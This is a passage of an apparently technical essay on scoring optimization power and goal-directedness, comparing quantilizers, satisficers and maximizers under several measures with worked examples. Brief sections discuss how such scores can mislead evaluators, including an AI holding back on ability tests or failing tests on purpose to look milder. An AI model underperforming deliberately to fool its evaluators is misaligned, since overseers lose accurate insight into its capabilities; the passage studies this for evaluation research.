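- *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
- *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
- *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
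- *Strict monotonicity.* An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- *Convex-linearity.* An agent that randomizes between two actions gets the average of their scores, weighted by how often it takes each.
- *Interesting and not weird.* The score should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't, and it shouldn't depend on irrelevant details.

They prove that a score has the first six properties only if it is expected utility, rescaled and shifted by a constant. Convex-linearity means that the score is an average of numbers attached to individual outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that these averages must rank gambles exactly as expected utility does. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the numbers must then be the utilities multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The score must be zero when expected utility is unchanged, which determines the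 shift and leaves only the scale to choose.

The seventh property is informal, so the result does not quite prove that no measure can have all seven. The scale could depend on the default distribution and the utility function in some subtle and useful way, though MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result moderately strong evidence against that.

The choice of scale does not affect the ratio of a mild optimizer's score to a maximizer's. In the thousand-action example, the quantilizer raises expected utility by 0.45 over the default and the maximizer raises it by 0.4995, so the quantilizer gets 90 percent of the maximizer's score under any measure with the first six properties. Under Yudkowsky's measure, it gets 47 percent.

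Yudkowsky's measure has the two invariance properties and convex-linearity, but not the other three. To show that it violates strict monotonicity, *Optimisation Measures* uses three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best and worst outcomes with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The measure favors the gamble because it scores the best outcome much higher than the middle one and cannot score the worst below zero.

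In the thousand-action example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the best and worst actions has a mean utility of 0.5005, no better than the random chooser's. But it averages 4.98 bits, more than the quantilizer, whose mean utility is 0.9505.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the same two authors tried to fix the measure by weighting outcomes by utility as well as probability. They measured utility relative to the worst outcome and calculated what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. They rejected this version because adding a terrible but impossible outcome changes the score.

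They say that this could make the score arbitrarily low, but in the calculation it rises. The maximizer scores 8.97 bits on this version. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million raises this to 9.97 bits, the same as on the original measure. All 1,000 real outcomes are almost equally good compared with something so bad, so the weighting has no effect. The objection still stands, because an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

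### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His proposal starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from the default, regardless of any goal. The optimization score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. If an agent causes a large disturbance to get a result that a small one could have achieved, it gets credit only for the small one. When expected utility falls below the default, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to get back to the default level.

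*Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence to measure disturbance and shows that the resulting score has the first five properties. The post's formula averages over the default distribution, which would give every maximizer an infinite score. The figures below use KL divergence in the other direction, which gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) for the quantilizer. With a uniform default distribution, this version equals the MEG score of a single choice, as defined by MacDermott and colleagues.

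| Agent | Yudkowsky's score (bits) | Garrabrant's score (bits) | Share of the maximum gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 1.44 | 0 | 0% |
| Coin toss between best and worst | 4.98 | 0 | 0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 4.72 | 2.88 | 90% |
| Maximizer | 9.97 | 9.97 | 100% |

The quantilizer diverges from the default by 3.32 bits, but a softmax policy with β of about 20 reaches a mean utility of 0.9505 with only 2.88 bits, the minimum for that utility. The softmax policy takes the top action 2 percent of the time, twice as often as the quantilizer, so the policy that diverges least on average doesn't put the tightest limit on every action.

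The coin-tossing agent is a bigger problem for using this measure to check safety. It takes the top action half the time, 500 times as often as the default does, yet its score is zero. Garrabrant's measure depends only on how little optimization would be enough to achieve the agent's average utility, so a terrible action can cancel out an extreme one.

Softmax policies also appear in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which tries to define optimization in general, using a parameter k for optimizing power. At k = 0 the world keeps its initial distribution. As k rises, the expected value of the agent's target never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to the best states. A softmax policy that starts from the default distribution fits this definition, with β as the parameter. In a finite world, quantilizers fit it too, with k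 = log<sub>2</sub>(1/q).

The parameter k has different units for the quantilizer and the softmax policy. In the example, the two have the same mean utility, but k is 3.32 for the quantilizer and 20 for the softmax policy. The definition describes how a family of agents behaves as it grows stronger, but doesn't provide a scale for comparing members of different families.

### Easy successes and costly searches

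A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the agent's standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly higher, although both are equally easy to press. Getting a taco also takes far less effort in Berkeley than in a desert, and a person who is perfectly happy watching television at home would seem to have enormous optimization power.

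A default distribution that takes the surroundings into account partly answers this. If a person who presses buttons at random is equally likely to press either one, the best world has a default probability of one half and scores 1 bit. The commenter anticipated this reply and objected that working out the right default is "the entire problem", because it requires already knowing which things are easy. Quantilizers already face this difficulty, since the designer has to choose a base distribution.

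Other critics want the score to account for the time and computing power a search uses. If these are unlimited, even a crude exhaustive search gets the maximum score. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared a subtraction problem with a hard logical puzzle, where a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator that solves the subtraction problem would score as highly as a machine that solves the puzzle.

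The reply in that discussion was that resource limits already affect the outcome. If someone will smash an AI at the end of the year unless it has produced something, and it is still searching then, it has achieved nothing and scores zero. The score therefore belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. Yudkowsky's own answer was to separate optimization power, which describes the result, from intelligence, which he proposed measuring as optimization power divided by the resources used.

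Several recent measures count those resources.

- Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define an organism's search efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of the cost of a random walk divided by the organism's own cost. Their models of an amoeba following a chemical trail and a flatworm regrowing its head give savings from about two hundredfold to a sextillionfold (10<sup>21</sup>).
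- *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, counts the moves an AI system needs to solve each one on first contact and compares the number with a human baseline.
- Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, study language models that look for good solutions to problems such as planning delivery routes. From how often a search with a fixed budget finds a nearly optimal solution, they calculate an effective branching factor, roughly the number of tries needed per success. A lower factor means a better search.

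These measures are useful for comparing capabilities, but they can't show how mild an agent is. If random draws stand in for the random walk, a quantilizer that draws actions at random until one is good enough has a search efficiency of log<sub>10</sub>(1) = 0 for every value of q. A maximizer that checks all 1,000 actions also scores zero, because random draws need 1,000 tries on average to find the best one. The effective branching factor of the quantilizer's search is 1/q, so the mildest quantilizers score best on that measure because their targets are easier to hit.

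### Does the score depend on what the observer knows?

The default distribution is a set of beliefs, and some commenters found it strange that a fact about an agent should depend on them. One worried that people who understood how an agent works would find its behavior less surprising, and so would have to call it less optimized. Someone who wrote an optimization algorithm and could predict its result would then have to say it wasn't an optimizer at all.

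The measure is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, so learning more about the optimizer doesn't change the score. In a thread on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one of its authors makes this point with a robot that tidies a room. Suppose we are nearly certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, and give a tidy room a probability of only 1 in 2,048. The robot tidies it and scores 11 bits. If we become even more certain that the room would have stayed untidy, the score goes up.

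The critics still objected that a world without the robot is only imagined. The final suggestion in response was to run a controlled experiment, in which we set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only one of them. We can then observe the default, at least for systems that we can test repeatedly. However, the number of trials needed rises quickly with the score. To confirm the robot's 11 bits, we would have to leave many thousands of messy rooms alone and count how many became tidy by themselves.

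## Scoring by how well a goal predicts the behavior

Behavioral scores need no default distribution over outcomes. MEG, the measure from the earlier mouse-and-cheese example, requires only a candidate utility function and either the agent's policy or a long record of its choices.

### From a goal to a prediction

A goal alone does not predict behavior, because two agents with the same goal can differ in skill. MacDermott and colleagues therefore work with a range of predictions, one for each level of success:

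1. For every expected utility that some policy can achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy.
2. From these policies they pick the one that best predicts the agent. The accuracy of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the agent's action, averaged over the agent's choices.
3. They subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which is −ln N for N actions.

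Step 1 follows the principle of maximum entropy, a rule from statistics that a model should include no assumptions beyond the stated facts. Here the facts are the goal and how well the agent does at it. For a single choice, the policies in step 1 are exactly the softmax policies, so step 2 is finding the best β.

Suppose the mouse gets a utility of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. If it moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, its odds of going the right way are 4 to 1. The two utilities differ by 2, so a softmax policy gives odds of exp(2β) to 1, and the best fit is β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This model has an accuracy of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a uniform guess has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, the 0.19 nats quoted earlier. For a mouse that never misses, the fit keeps improving as β grows, so the accuracy approaches zero and the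 score approaches 0.69.

Fitting β also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behavior, often uses a softmax policy with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that never misses, the accuracy of such a model is −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the same mouse seems more goal-directed just because the utilities are larger. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the same flaw in a proposal by John Wentworth, which turns utilities into probabilities with a fixed softmax. Each extra unit of expected utility then counts as one extra bit, so doubling the utilities doubles the difference between any two agents' scores. Under MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β and does not change the score.

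The best β can be negative, which describes an agent that favors worse actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who disagrees can give a negative score to agents that do worse than random.

They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Larger problems can provide more evidence, so scores are comparable only within one decision problem. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes four separate choices among the 1,000 actions scores 8.0 nats in total, more than the 6.9 nats of a maximizer that chooses once. The score also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the designer splits the worst action into 1,000 trivial variants, the maximizer's score rises from 6.9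 to 7.6 nats, although its behavior is the same.

### Only the average utility counts

In a softmax policy, the logarithm of an action's probability rises in a straight line with its utility:

ln π<sub>β</sub>(a) = β × U(a) − ln Z(β).

Here Z(β) is the sum of exp(β × U) over all the actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To get the score for a given β, we average this over the agent's choices and add ln N for the uniform guess:

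score at β = β × (agent's mean utility) − ln Z(β) + ln N.

At every β, the score depends on the agent only through its mean utility. Two agents with the same mean utility therefore have the same MEG, however differently they behave.

The slope of this expression in β is the agent's mean utility minus the softmax policy's. The expression has a single peak where the two are equal, so the best model is the softmax policy with the same mean utility as the agent. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm uses the same difference, raising β when the agent's mean utility is higher than the model's and lowering it when the agent's is lower.

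In the thousand-action example, the quantilizer's mean utility of 0.9505 gives β ≈ 20 and a score of 1.996 nats, or 2.88 bits. The maximizer scores 6.91 nats, or 9.97 bits. An agent that takes the best action about 95 percent of the time and the worst action otherwise also has a mean utility of 0.9505, so it gets the same score as the quantilizer, although it takes the top action 95 times as often. If the top action is the one that crashes the market, this agent is more dangerous than the quantilizer.

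For a known goal, MEG ranks agents that do better than random in the same order as mean utility does, but spaces them differently. Raising mean utility from the random chooser's 0.5005 to 0.9505 adds 2.0 nats (2.88 bits), and the last 0.0495 adds another 4.9 nats. A designer who sees a score of 2.88 bits out of a possible 9.97 learns that the agent gives up about 5 percent of the maximum utility, but not how it does so.

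The same calculation explains why, for a single choice and a uniform default, MEG matches Garrabrant's measure, which is the smallest KL divergence from the default among policies that do at least as well as the agent. At the best β, MEG equals ln N minus the entropy of the softmax policy, which is that policy's KL divergence from the default. The softmax policy is the most random policy with that mean utility, so no policy that does as well is closer to uniform. The two measures differ for agents that do worse than the default, where Garrabrant's measure is negative and MEG is positive.

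The uniform guess is a poor benchmark when some of the available actions are rare for good reasons. In the trading example, a uniform policy manipulates the price a quarter of the time and has a mean utility of 1.5. Human traders mostly keep cash and average 0.71, so the β that best predicts their behavior is negative, at −0.72. They score 0.27 nats, as if they were weakly trying to lose money, while the 0.2-quantilizer averages 2.05 and scores only 0.12. On this measure, the trusted human behavior is more goal-directed than the quantilizer built from it, and both score far below the maximizer's 1.39.

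### Goals that take many steps

Most agents make a series of choices. A Markov decision process is a standard model of this, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the current action. A softmax policy for such a process must take later steps into account, so it uses two quantities that depend on each other:

- The soft Q-value of an action in a given state, Q(s, a), is the expected utility at this step plus the expected soft value of the next state.
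- The soft value of a state, V(s), is (1/β) × ln of the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a)) over all the actions available there.

The calculation starts at the last step, where Q is the expected utility, and works backward. The log probability of taking action a in state s is then β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

To score the agent, we add these logarithms over all its steps and take the average. Each Q-value contains the soft value of the next state, and the next step subtracts that same soft value, so nearly all the soft values cancel. What remains is

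β × (expected total utility − expected soft value of the starting state).

The agent can't influence where it starts, so only its expected total utility matters, as with a single choice. A cautious agent and a reckless one with the same expected total utility therefore get the same MEG for that goal, whatever routes they take.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, they compute the score for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest. If the class is a neural network, their algorithm adjusts the network and β together. It can get stuck at a local maximum, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

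This version of the measure gives a higher score to the uniform satisficer from the thousand-action example. Suppose the goal is "is it good enough?", which gives a utility of 1 to the top 100 actions and 0 to the rest. The satisficer always achieves this goal, and the most random policy that does so also picks uniformly among those 100. That policy gives each of the satisficer's choices a probability of 1/100, compared with 1/1000 for a uniform guess over all the actions. The satisficer therefore scores log<sub>2</sub>(10) = 3.32 bits, up from 2.88 on the original goal. In general, a uniform satisficer's score is log<sub>2</sub>(1/q), where q is the fraction of actions that clear the threshold.

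An observer who searches for the best explanation will therefore conclude that the agent is a perfect maximizer (β = ∞) of an easy goal. This is a reasonable description of a satisficer, but it is misleading for a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, which reaches the same policy by ranking actions on the original goal.

The observer can also allow any goal over the actions themselves. Setting the utility of each action to the logarithm of the agent's probability of taking it makes the softmax policy with β = 1 identical to the agent's policy. No prediction can do better, so the score is log N minus the entropy of the agent's policy. The quantilizer's entropy is log<sub>2</sub>(100) = 6.64 bits, so its score is 3.32 bits, and no goal predicts its behavior better than "is it good enough?" does.

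The table gives MEG in bits for several agents in the thousand-action example under the three kinds of goal.

| Agent | Mean utility | Original goal | "Is it good enough?" | Any goal over actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0.5005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1, or uniform satisficer | 0.9505 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 8.50 |
| Always the 50th best action | 0.951 | 2.89 | 3.32 | 9.97 |
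| Maximizer | 1 | 9.97 | 3.32 | 9.97 |

The three middle agents score almost the same on the original goal, although one of them takes the top action 90 percent of the time and another never does. The threshold goal does not distinguish the quantilizer from the maximizer. Scores in the last column depend only on how random each agent is, so the agent that always takes the 50th best action scores as high as the maximizer. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

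Each entry in the last column is at least as high as the others in its row, and a theorem in their paper explains why. If an agent can influence some result only through an intermediate variable, its score for the best goal about the intermediate variable is at least as high as its score for the best goal about the result. An agent can influence whether its action is good enough only by choosing the action, so the best goal about actions always scores at least as high as the best goal about being good enough. Similarly, an agent must appear at least as directed toward tomorrow's state of the world as toward next week's.

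Randomness lowers the score less when the base distribution is uneven. The 0.2-quantilizer of human trading buys a single stock 95 percent of the time, so its entropy is only 0.29 bits. It scores 1.71 bits if the observer allows any goal over actions and 0.18 bits if the goal is profit, which are 86 percent and 9 percent of the maximizer's 2 bits.

Searching for a goal also makes it easy to overfit. Suppose we have only ten recorded choices by the thousand-action quantilizer. About 63 percent of the time, all ten are different, and a goal that rewards exactly those actions scores log<sub>2</sub>(1000/10) = 6.64 bits, twice the true figure of 3.32. Even with a long record, similar goals are hard to tell apart. A goal with a slightly lower threshold that accepts the top 110 actions scores 3.18 bits on the quantilizer's true policy, not far below 3.32.

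Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, treat this as a general problem of granularity. They ask how we could tell an agent that wants to win a tennis match from one that wants to win it by a certain margin. Similarly, a mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is compatible with much of this because it draws on Dennett, who also tied goals to their usefulness for prediction. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, also accepts that a system generally has many interpretations as an agent. A MEG score therefore means little to a designer without the list of goals considered.

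### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind pushes it one extra square upward with probability 0.3. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility version, a small neural network could assign any utility to the squares.

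The first experiment used epsilon-greedy policies, with ε running from 0.1 to 0.9. The scores are in nats.

| ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known utility | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Unknown utility | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall toward zero as the agent becomes more random. The small rise at the end of the first row may occur because, as shown above, known-utility MEG is zero when the agent's return equals that of a random policy and positive when its return is higher or lower. An almost random agent that drifts toward the goal may fall off the cliff slightly more often than a fully random one, and would then score as a very weak pessimizer.

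The gap between the rows matters more for mild optimizers. At ε = 0.1 the agent still picks the best move more than nine times out of ten, yet it scores only 2.4 for the real reward. A different goal, learned by the network, scores eleven times as high for the same behavior. Known-utility MEG depends only on the return, and a few random moves near a cliff lower the return sharply, so a competent agent with a little added randomness looks almost aimless. In the thousand-action example, where mistakes lower the return less, the epsilon-greedy agent with the same ε kept 29 percent of the maximizer's score.

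The second experiment kept the agent optimal and made the task easier. The researchers widened the goal region from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

When the goal region is larger, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. Known-utility MEG drops from 37.8 to 16.8 as the region grows from one square to three, then rises slightly at four, although the paper describes a steady decline. Unknown-utility MEG hardly changes, because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, just as it would for an agent that wanted only those squares.

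Every agent in this second table is a maximizer that always takes the best available action. A designer who used known-utility MEG to test for mildness would still rate the agents with easy goals as milder. Similarly, the satisficer's score in the outcome-based tables rose and fell with the availability of good options.

The first row of the table also shows that the search for a goal can fall short. The network should be able to represent something close to the real reward, so its best score should be about as high as the known-utility score or higher. The search found an average score of 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the known utility, because the algorithm provides only a lower bound.

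### Limits on what a score can show

To compute MEG, the scorer must be able to run other policies in the agent's environment as well as observe the agent, because it needs to know what a softmax policy would achieve there. This may take too much computation in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on small grids, using an ordinary laptop.

A low MEG score doesn't show that an agent has no goal, because the agent may be pursuing something the scorer didn't think to measure. Describing the options coarsely can also change the score, for example by recording only whether the mouse got the cheese and not how much it got.

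The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters. Two agents that would behave the same way in almost every situation can have arbitrarily different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict the agent's behavior in familiar conditions only because it coincides with the real goal there. For example, a mouse that always turns left seems to be seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the left. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and checking whether the goal still predicts the behavior could expose such cases, but they leave this to future work.

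Rajcic and Søgaard also raise awkward cases, such as a grid with no cheese. Every route is then equally good for a cheese-seeking mouse, so a random walk looks the same as a determined search. MEG is zero here, by a theorem that no system is goal-directed toward something it cannot affect. They reply that since zero is also the highest possible score here, all behavior is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is a fair point about the wording, but a score that measures evidence of goal-directedness should be zero when nothing the mouse does could provide such evidence.

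Their example with two mice is harder. If the mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. One mouse may move away from the cheese as a bluff, or because it has a poor sense of smell. A model that treats the other mouse as part of a fixed environment cannot represent the bluff, and models that can represent it grow very quickly with the number of possible strategies.

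### Agent or device?

An earlier behavioral test, from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), compares how easily a system's behavior can be predicted by describing it as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which simply reacts to its inputs. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground. AlphaGo's neural network, which can play Go well without any search, is simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would require a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

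The test starts with even odds between the agent and device descriptions, then compares how probable each makes the recorded actions. The agent description averages over a list of goals. For each goal, it assumes an epsilon-greedy policy and averages over all possible values of ε, so the observer doesn't need to know how often the agent acts at random. The device description is a table that gives the probability of each action based on what the system sees ahead of it and its last action. These probabilities are estimated from the record.

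Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Reaching each balloon was one possible goal. The numbers below are negative log likelihoods in nats, so the description with the lower number predicts the path better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
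| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92 percent) |

The verdict in the fifth row holds only if the agent description allows the goal to change. Otherwise the agent description scores 92.14 and the device description fits better. In the last row, a uniform guess among the four directions would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either description. The method has only two categories, so it classifies a random walker as a device.

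A quantilizer would score poorly on this test if the only goal on the list were the original utility function, because an epsilon-greedy model distinguishes only the best action from the rest. The thousand-action quantilizer takes the best action one time in a hundred, compared with one in a thousand by chance, so the best-fitting value of ε is 0.99. The model then improves on a uniform guess by just 0.02 bits per choice, while a softmax model improves on it by 2.88 bits. The epsilon-greedy model does not account for the quantilizer's other choices all being among the top 100 actions.

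A device description, which learns from the record which actions recur, would outscore the agent description within a few dozen choices. The observer would conclude that the quantilizer is a device without a goal. If the list of goals also included "is it good enough?", the agent description would match the policy with ε = 0, gain 3.32 bits per choice and score much higher than the device description. The observer would therefore classify the same agent as a device or as a flawless goal-seeker depending on whether the list included that one goal.

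In principle, the observer could include all computable goals and all computable devices and give shorter descriptions more weight. But a device description can include a small program that works out the best actions for any goal, so an agent's description as a device is never much longer than its description as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute. They warn that this can instead make everything look like an agent, and propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

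### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy without choosing a particular goal. They divide the probability that the policy is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function by the probability of drawing that policy at random from all possible policies. A ratio above 1 means that the policy is unusually good at serving some goal. In a stricter version, the random reward functions reward only a few states, so the optimal policies have to plan further ahead.

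Computing the ratio directly is impractical, so they train a classifier to predict whether a policy came from the first method or the second. If the two are equally common in training and the classifier assigns probability p to the first, the ratio is p / (1 − p). In 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was how often a policy chose to stay in the same state. Policies that were optimal for some reward did this less often than random ones.

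They also found signs that the classifiers measure something other than goal-directedness. In a simulated taxi task, they scrambled 70 to 80 of the policies' actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its behavior served no consistent long-term goal. The classifiers rated the scrambled policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

The ratio doesn't distinguish between actions in the thousand-action example. If every action's reward is random, each of the 1,000 actions is equally likely to be the best, so the maximizer's action and the worst action both get a ratio of 1. The method needs tasks with several steps, where some policies do well under many more reward functions than others.

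The basic definition also requires exact optimality, which real agents never achieve, so Xu and Rivera draw a tolerance at random and accept any policy whose expected reward is within that distance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the original goal, the 0.1-quantilizer would qualify, because its mean utility is 0.0495 below the maximum. The quantilizer and the maximizer would then both count as near-optimal, even though the quantilizer's randomness makes it safer.

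Their appendix compares the ratio with a definition by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. For a given utility function, she takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent and subtracts the length of the utility function's description. The agent's score is the largest such difference over all utility functions. Like Garrabrant's measure, this credits an agent only for what the least demanding substitute would need. A quantilizer would get little credit if a short, fixed rule could match its average result, even if its individual actions were rare.

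### Comparing an agent with the best it could do

Known-utility MEG ranks agents by their average performance, so it cannot distinguish an agent that holds back from one that lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) criticize MEG and several other measures for this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, and argue that performance reveals more about capability than about goal-directedness.

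Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, raise the same concern and add that a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or fail a test on purpose, because doing so serves those goals. Their behavioral measures compare a language model's moves on a grid with those of an optimal policy. They include the fraction of moves that are optimal and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 bits for identical policies to 1 bit for policies with no action in common. These measures suit the grid task but would make a poor test of mildness, because the thousand-action quantilizer lies 0.96 bits from the maximizer, almost as far as the random chooser at 0.99.

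In one of their experiments, they placed a key in a maze that had no locked door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of its attempts, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of them, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Under a softmax or epsilon-greedy model, those moves would count as noise, although they had a consistent direction. A mild optimizer's departures from the best action could also result from a second goal, which a lower MEG score on the first goal would not reveal.

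Everitt and colleagues adjust the score for the agent's ability. They take the agent's average return, subtract the return of a random policy, and divide by the same difference for the best policy within the agent's ability. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if it performs the task poorly, and 0 means that it does no better than the random policy.

For the quantilizer, the numerator is 0.9505 − 0.5005 = 0.45. If it could have identified the top action, the denominator is 0.4995 and it scores 0.90. The agent described earlier, whose estimates are too coarse to tell the top 100 actions apart, can do no better than pick one of them at random, so it scores 1. The two agents behave identically, so their scores differ only because their estimated abilities differ. Everitt and colleagues estimate ability from separate tests on parts of the task, such as measuring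 the height of a block before building a tower with it. This assumes that the agent tries its hardest on those parts. If it holds back there too, the estimate of its ability will be too low, and it will appear to be trying its hardest on the full task when it isn't.

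## Telling a mild optimizer from a weak or confused one

An agent may score lower than a maximizer because it is designed to hold back, because it can't find anything better, or because it often fails to do what it knows is best. To see whether the scores distinguish these cases, we can construct other agents with the same mean utility (0.9505) as the 0.1-quantilizer in the thousand-action example.

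- The weak searcher draws 19 actions at random and takes the best of them. It would take a better one if it came across it.
- The softmax chooser has a rationality parameter β of 20. It considers every action, but its judgment is noisy.
- The erratic maximizer is an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.099. It takes the top action about 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random.

The table gives three scores in bits. The last column is the policy's KL divergence from a uniform choice among the 1,000 actions.

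| Agent | Known-utility MEG | Average outcome score | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.88 | 4.72 | 3.32 |
| Weak searcher, best of 19 | 2.88 | 5.05 | 2.88 |
| Softmax chooser, β = 20 | 2.88 | 5.08 | 2.88 |
| Erratic maximizer, ε = 0.099 | 2.88 | 9.12 | 8.51 |

Known-utility MEG depends only on mean utility, so it is the same for all four. A designer who relied on it would accept an agent that takes the most extreme action nine times out of ten.

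An evaluator can identify the erratic maximizer from its outcome score, because it usually gets the best result available, but can hardly distinguish the other three. A quantilizer's score varies by about 1.3 bits from one choice to the next, so the 0.33-bit gap between it and the weak searcher stays within two standard errors until the evaluator has seen more than 60 choices.

KL divergence separates the quantilizer from the weak searcher and the softmax chooser, but the quantilizer scores higher. It always chooses from the top 100 actions, while the other two choose outside them 13.5 percent of the time, so its policy is more concentrated. An evaluator who took a lower score to mean a milder agent would judge the quantilizer, which is designed for restraint, to be less mild than two agents that simply perform badly. Calculating KL divergence also requires the probability of every action,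 which takes thousands of observations to estimate.

### Why more of the same data can't settle it

The rivals above have slightly different policies from the quantilizer, so they can be told apart with a long enough record. But the agent from the first section, whose estimates are too coarse to distinguish the top 100 actions, has exactly the same policy as the quantilizer, so any score computed from the policy is the same for both.

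Collecting more choices doesn't help, because both explanations give any record of choices the same probability. The choices therefore never change an evaluator's initial belief about which explanation is right. An evaluator who starts out thinking the two are equally likely will still think so after a million choices.

Economists face the same problem when they study satisficing in people. Dean (2017) explains in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* that satisficing with a fixed search order predicts the same choices as maximizing. Aguiar and colleagues proved that if the order can change freely, satisficing fits any choices. Economists therefore can't test the model with final choices unless they add assumptions or collect another kind of data.

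An evaluator of AI systems can similarly assume something about how weak agents fail, change the tested agent's circumstances, or measure its ability another way.

### Comparing likelihoods

The simplest test is to assume a specific policy for each explanation and compare how probable each policy makes the observed choices. The quantilizer model gives each of the top 100 actions a probability of 1 percent. The softmax model with the same mean utility gives the best action 2 percent and the 100th best 0.27 percent. Choosing the best action is therefore evidence for softmax by 2 to 1, while choosing the 100th best is evidence for the quantilizer by 3.7 to 1.

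When a quantilizer makes the choices, the log-likelihood of the quantilizer model exceeds that of the best softmax model by an average of 0.31 nats per choice. This is the difference between the two KL scores in the table, converted to nats. Each choice typically multiplies the odds in favor of the quantilizer model by about 1.36, so starting from even odds, 15 choices typically give odds of about 100 to 1.

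If the agent is really a softmax chooser, 13.5 percent of its picks will fall below the cutoff on average. A quantilizer never picks there, so a single such pick refutes the quantilizer model. The evaluator may have to wait for one, since there is about an 11 percent chance that 15 choices include none.

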